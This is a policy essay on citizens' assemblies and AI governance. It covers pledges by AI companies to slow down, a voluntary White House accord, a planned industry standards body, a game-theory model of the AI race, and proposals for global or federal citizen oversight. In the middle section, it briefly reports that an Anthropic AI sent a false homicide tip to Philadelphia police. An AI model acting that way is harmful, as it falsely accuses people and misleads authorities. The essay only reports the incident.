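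The American consultation concerned a decision about frontier AI, and it shows how hard it is to tell whether public comments influenced the outcome. Anonymous commenters strongly favoured open models, and in July 2024 the agency in charge advised against restricting downloadable weights for the time being. Several large companies had also taken that position, and the agency might have given the same advice if nobody had commented. Courts expect American agencies to answer significant comments when they make binding rules, but this was only a request for comment, so the agency had no such duty.

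A reply doesn't guarantee action either. Australia published a response in January 2024 and considered mandatory rules for high-risk AI, but in December 2025 it decided to rely mainly on existing laws.

### What moved power

These cases suggest that four arrangements do different jobs.

Governments find it harder to overrule a citizens' assembly when they have promised in advance to follow its recommendations. Such a promise worked in South Korea, where the question was simple and the cabinet could act alone, but worked badly in France, where the question was not simple and the cabinet could not act alone. The chief executive of an AI company could similarly promise to keep a model private if an assembly recommended it, because the company can do that by itself.

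A referendum lets voters make the final decision. Under a duty to reply, politicians still decide but must justify their decision, which is probably why this duty is the easiest of the four to get. A permanent body that sets its own agenda stops the government from avoiding a question. East Belgium combines such a body with a duty to reply, but its parliament can still reject all of the body's recommendations.

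None of these assemblies made a binding decision in the strict sense. Moon could lawfully have cancelled the reactors, and the Irish government could have declined to call a vote. In the strongest cases, the assemblies still gained power in practice because ignoring their results would have embarrassed the government, but embarrassment constrains a government less when a decision is urgent, secret or worth billions.

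### What the cases can't establish

Governments decide when to hold an assembly, and they may hold one when they already want to act. Irish politicians needed a way to handle an issue that voters were ready to reconsider. Macq and Jacquet, cited by Fiket and colleagues, found that political elites often support assemblies to restore trust in institutions, and less often to give power away. In Snohomish County, the council voted 3–1 in July 2025 to use an assembly, and Nehring and Mead then suggested AI as the topic, partly because it seemed less polarising than others. High uptake on topics chosen this way would not show how a government would treat advice it did not want.

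The choice of problems can also bias uptake downward. A government may hand a problem to an assembly because it does not know how to solve it or wants to delay a decision. Low uptake might then reflect the difficulty of the problem more than contempt for the public.

A fair test of whether assemblies change policy would need a comparison. A government willing to hold several assemblies could choose their topics at random from a longer list, then compare what it did about those topics with what it did about the others. A less ambitious option would be to publish its plans before an assembly meets, so that researchers could later tell which policies it had already planned.

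Snohomish County may provide a small test of whether an assembly's approval affects what a government does. Proposals needed 80 per cent of the votes to become formal recommendations, but the assembly's report also lists those that fell short and still won more than half. A proposal with 24 votes became a recommendation, while one with 23 was almost as popular and did not. If the council eventually adopts many more of the proposals just above the threshold than just below it, the assembly's approval probably made a difference. With only a few dozen proposals, though, the result would be no more than suggestive.

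## Could an assembly outside the companies set limits on frontier AI?

In the autumn of 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said that the technology was advancing too fast, and the companies then began to build their own system of oversight, with President Trump's approval. Some reformers would rather have an assembly of ordinary people, independent of both the companies and national governments, set limits. It would have a harder task than the assemblies in Ireland or France, because rival companies and rival countries would have to trust it.

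### Pledges to slow down

The first public pressure came from employees. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister, reports in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (2026) that more than 1,000 people at leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in late July. The letter asked the US government to support international cooperation on how fast AI may improve itself.

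On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive agreed, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. In June he had called for binding regulation modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. Now he also promised to give outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic, a step that needed no law (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI within hours, and on 23 September he told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down.

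In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that an unrestrained race is likely to end badly, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that when Amodei called for a slower race, Anthropic was winning it and was about to sell shares to the public. Even if Amodei was sincere, rivals had a reason to doubt him, since a slower race could help the company in front.

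*AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes the companies as still "pressing ahead" in October. Anthropic's pause of 30 November went further than its September pledge, but it covers only the general release of new advanced models, so rivals can't tell from it how fast Anthropic is improving the models it keeps to itself.

### The accord and the Standards Authority

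Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives its formal name as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company promised to adopt internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and set up a committee of its own board to read the auditors' reports. The signatories accepted that these steps might one day become law.

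Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. He suggested a committee of about 10 people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and said he would name someone to oversee the agreement, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had begun discussing a joint body before Amodei published his essay. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against one, according to Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. The three companies originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the administration, so they decided to go ahead alone. They hoped to launch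 the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The companies had not said what it could do to a member that broke the rules.

The companies modelled their plan on FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator. FINRA's power to expel a firm matters because the law requires most brokers to belong to it. AI developers have no legal duty to join the Standards Authority, so a company that it expelled could carry on as before.

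| Arrangement | Who sits on it | Who can overrule or end it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Independent testers whom each company lets in | The company |
| Board committees under the accord | Directors of each company | The rest of the company's board |
| White House committee | About 10 people, by Trump's estimate | The president |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | The three companies were considering well-known figures for chief executive | The member companies, which can leave |

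The public has no seat on any of these bodies. The federal government can also override the whole system. In October Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the police in Philadelphia. According to VandeHei and Allen, the White House's Super Intelligence Force then announced that reporting security incidents and repairing any harm was "not optional" for companies.

In other respects the government has done little. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026), Karen Kornbluh, a former American diplomat who wants binding rules, describes the federal testing regime as voluntary and secret. The centre that runs it has a budget of about $10 million a year. Kornbluh also reports that Trump said in China the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology.

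### Why rivals can't simply agree

Many executives want to slow down but don't. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, a 2026 essay by Hélène Landemore and Tang, explains this with the stag hunt, a game named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag, but one who doubts that the others will stay will go after the hare.

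In this comparison, the stag is a pace of development slow enough to be safe, and the hare is the lead that a company gets by racing. The following numbers are illustrative and show how much one lab gains in each case:

| | Its rival slows down | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The lab slows down | 4 | 0 |
| The lab races | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the chance that the rival slows down. On average, the lab gets

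- 4p + 0 × (1 − p) = 4p if it slows down
- 3p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 + p if it races.

Slowing down is the better choice only if 4p is greater than 2 + p, which means p must exceed two thirds. A lab that puts the chance of its rival also slowing down at 60 per cent expects 2.4 from slowing down and 2.6 from racing, so it races. Its rival may reason the same way, and then each gets 2 when both could have had 4.

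More rivals make the problem worse. If a lab has five competitors and the slowdown fails when any one of them races, the chance that all five slow down must exceed two thirds. If the five decide independently, the lab must be about 92 per cent sure that each will slow down.

All this depends on a shared slowdown being worth more than a lead. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, a lab would do better to race, whatever its rival did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and trust between the labs would not solve it. Landemore and Tang reject that description because a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. This is plausible for humanity as a whole, but some of the people who decide, such as an executive who doubts the danger or a general who expects a lasting military advantage, might well value a lead at 5.

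The essay describes a race among American companies within a larger race between the United States and China. The companies and American officials often cite the race with China as a reason not to accept binding rules on the companies, so trust between American labs might not be enough.

### What a witness could add

Landemore and Tang argue that rivals need assurance, which requires verification and a witness they all find credible. The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI could do some of the verification. But the labs engage these evaluators and set their risk thresholds, so a favourable report may not convince a competitor, let alone a foreign government. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the labs and national governments.

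An assembly that could only repeat the labs' promises, without verifying them, would not change p. A lab that plans to race still wants its rival to slow down, because its payoff is then 3 instead of 2. It therefore has a reason to promise restraint whether or not it plans to keep the promise, as the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out about games of this kind in 1990.

An assembly might still help if two labs are both willing to slow down but mean different things by it, such as smaller training runs or later releases. If the assembly defined a limit that both accepted, each lab could at least know what it was expecting the other to do.

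With verification, the witness's independence could matter a great deal. Suppose a lab thinks there is an even chance that its rival is slowing down, and an evaluator then reports that it is. If evaluators say this about 80 per cent of labs that are slowing down and 20 per cent of labs that are racing, the chance rises to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

That is above two thirds, so the lab slows down too. But if the evaluators want to keep the rival's goodwill, they might give the same favourable report on 60 per cent of racing labs. The chance then rises only to 0.57, so the lab races. An assembly could prevent this by hiring the evaluators itself and publishing their findings.

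Verification also limits the damage from misplaced trust. If evaluators caught a racing rival early enough for the lab to catch up, the lab's payoff from slowing down alone might be 1 instead of 0. The lab would then need only a 50% chance that its rival was slowing down to justify slowing down too.

Sanctions make racing less attractive. A penalty of 1 for racing would cut the required chance from two thirds to one third, and a penalty of 2 would remove the need for trust. Tang compares AI with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, which companies replaced only after the Montreal Protocol set a date for phasing them out. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that hadn't joined, so the comparison supports shared rules with penalties more than it supports an assembly.

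It is less clear that the witness should be a group of laypeople. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites with professional staff, and rival states generally accept its measurements. A citizens' assembly would have the advantage of members not appointed by any government, but those members would have to trust the inspectors on technical matters.

If the assembly set the limit itself, its findings would also lose some of their value as neutral evidence, because a lab that disliked the limit might distrust the findings too. The assembly also might not choose a slow pace. A poll that Austin cites found that 63 per cent of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to allow time for safeguards, but according to Landemore, people in Africa and India more often put development first.

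### Members from authoritarian states

An assembly can't do much about the AI race between the United States and China if the Chinese government distrusts it. If organisers drew a global assembly of 100 people in proportion to population, about 17 would come from China. The government could refuse to let organisers recruit them, or pressure those who took part. A secret ballot would protect their votes but not what they said in discussion.

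Beijing would have an easy reason to reject the result if the assembly excluded China, and so would Washington if Beijing chose the Chinese members. A small group under pressure could also block a decision. If a proposal needs 75 of 100 votes and all 17 Chinese members are forced to oppose it, 75 of the other 83 members, about 90 per cent, must support it. A lower threshold would weaken this veto but would also make it easier to adopt a limit over the objections of a country whose cooperation is essential.

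Any government that sees AI as a matter of national security, not just China's, could pressure its citizens or restrict what inspectors tell them.

### Three other proposals

The idea of governing AI through people chosen by lot predates the current AI race and was the subject of *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023). By September 2024, campaigners had five practical proposals for global deliberation on AI to discuss, according to *OpenGovHub discussion* (Davies, 2024). *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) described a Global Citizens' Assembly that organisers were setting up, though its first subject was climate change.

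Three proposals would give the public a role sooner or with more government support. Landemore has proposed a worldwide consultation that would start on the AI companies' own platforms. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* describes a People's AI Constitution Council, whose choices would influence what the American government buys. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign calls for public deliberation to become part of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

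| | Three-tier consultation | People's AI Constitution Council | Citizens' track at the UN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Platform users first, then online participants, then local, national and global assemblies | 100 people who represent the United States, for two-year terms | Community assemblies and a global deliberation |
| Funding | AI companies at first, with public money for the assemblies | Presumably the federal government | Partner organisations, with the non-profit Connected by Data as interim secretariat |
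| Powers | Writing a global constitution for AI | Choosing three constitutions for AI models | Informing talks between governments |
| Reason to comply | Reputation, and access to joint research and chips | Access to federal contracts | Political pressure |

### A consultation run through chatbots

Landemore would prefer a worldwide process that met in person, but fears there isn't time for one. In the first tier of her plan, chatbots would ask people what they want from AI and what it should never do. AI companies can already reach a large share of humanity. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and Meta AI and Google's Gemini have about as many each. This tier could produce a draft constitution within months.

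In the second tier, AI facilitators would help people discuss and revise the draft together online. In the third, local and national assemblies would examine it, ideally alongside referendums, and a global assembly under the UN would approve or replace it. If time ran out, the world would still have the earlier draft.

A very large consultation can still be unrepresentative. Suppose a billion people answer and 60 per cent want faster development, while only 35 per cent of the other seven billion agree. The consultation's result would be 60 per cent, but the true figure would be about 38 per cent. A random sample of 1,000 people would probably come much closer. The American platforms also don't officially operate in mainland China, so the first tier would miss most people there unless Chinese companies joined. Landemore concedes that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, and compares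 it with early democratic constitutions. Men wrote those without women, and later generations corrected them.

The plan's dependence on the companies' models is harder to correct. A company's model would ask the questions, interpret the answers and help write a document meant to restrain the company. Landemore cites an *Economist* investigation that compared 25 frontier models with a survey of values in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and some were more secular or individualist than those of any society on earth.

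She suggests having models from several labs argue over the draft, which would leave a record of their disagreements. This would help when the labs' interests differ, but all the labs may want a constitution with little about the pace of development. A university could check for such omissions by running the same answers through a model on its own computers, and people could read a random sample of the answers. Both checks would require the companies to hand over the raw answers, with names removed.

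Landemore's proposed penalties, such as losing access to joint research and chips, would most hurt those who depend on others for chips. The United States has more control over the supply of advanced chips than any other country, and it would be unlikely to cut off its own leading labs for breaking a document it had never ratified.

### Enforcement through government purchasing

The People's AI Constitution Council would not need a treaty. Its members would spend three months learning about AI before their terms began. They would then choose three constitutions, similar to the one Anthropic gives Claude, from a pool that included some from the frontier labs.

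A government can enforce such a choice by refusing to buy models that follow any other constitution. Similarly, in July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards for truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The Council would let a group of citizens choose the principles instead.

A company could still refuse and give up its federal sales. If federal agencies had supplied 2 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, for example, refusing would have cost it about $660 million. A loss of that size may be enough to make a company change its chatbot's principles, but probably not to make it delay its most valuable model. The government could increase the loss by requiring its contractors to buy approved models too. A company might also sell an approved version to the government and a different one to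 everyone else, so the rule would need to cover everything a supplier sells.

Choosing a constitution from a list is faster than drafting one, and the Council would already be in office when a new model appeared. But members could not require anything that every constitution on the list left out. If most of the constitutions came from the labs, the list might include no limits on training or release.

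The Council's briefings raise a similar concern. Experts from government and industry would write them, and the federal testing centre would probably help check them. That centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which ordered the suspension of Fable. Members would need the right to call their own witnesses, including critics of both the companies and the administration. Congress would also have to write the purchasing rule into law, because a president could otherwise cancel it with a new order.

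### A citizens' track at the United Nations

The UN dialogue brings governments together to discuss AI but can't impose rules on them. After events in Geneva in July 2026, Citizens' Track on AI published recommendations for supporting public deliberation at the next dialogue. By September it was designing community assemblies with its supporters, which include the Global Citizens' Assembly and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation.

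This approach avoids the companies' platforms and gives people outside the United States and China a way to be heard. Local assemblies can also discuss effects that a global group might miss, such as the loss of call centre jobs in Manila. But separate assemblies may reach conflicting conclusions, and whoever combines them would have a lot of influence over the final message.

Governments would not have to act on that message, and evidence from national assemblies suggests that many would adopt only the parts they liked. Requiring them to reply, as East Belgium's parliament must, would be a modest improvement.

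Slowness is a serious weakness of any process that waits for diplomats. Kornbluh cites a finding by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier pace. At that rate, models would improve as much during a six-month deliberation as they used to in a year. An assembly would do better to set limits in advance on what models may do, as Xiyue suggests for emergencies, than to judge each new model.

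### Giving a limit the force of law

An assembly can't fine a company or switch off its computers, so a government would have to enforce the assembly's limits. American politicians have begun to propose laws that could enforce such limits. Kornbluh describes a bill by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy under which testers assigned by the government would check models before release or broad internal use. Under proposals in an expert report for California's governor, Gavin Newsom, the state could order a dangerous model shut down. Under a plan from Senator Mark Kelly, federal agencies would have six months to define levels of hazard and the safeguards each level requires.

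As Kornbluh describes them, none of these plans includes a citizens' assembly, and legislators can set limits without one. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, want to ban AI from improving itself in a self-reinforcing cycle. But an assembly could fit into a law like Kelly's. Agencies would describe the hazards, the assembly would decide how much risk to accept, and government testers would hold back any model that exceeded the limit.

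The law could also deal with slow deliberation. Kornbluh wants default rules to take effect if an agency misses its deadline. Congress could similarly set a strict temporary limit that lasts until the assembly reports. Companies would then have a reason to give the assembly evidence quickly, since delay would keep the limit in place.

Congress could repeal such a law, and inspectors enforcing it would have no right to enter a lab in Beijing. American labs would face penalties for racing each other, but the US and Chinese governments would each still have to judge whether the other country was slowing down.
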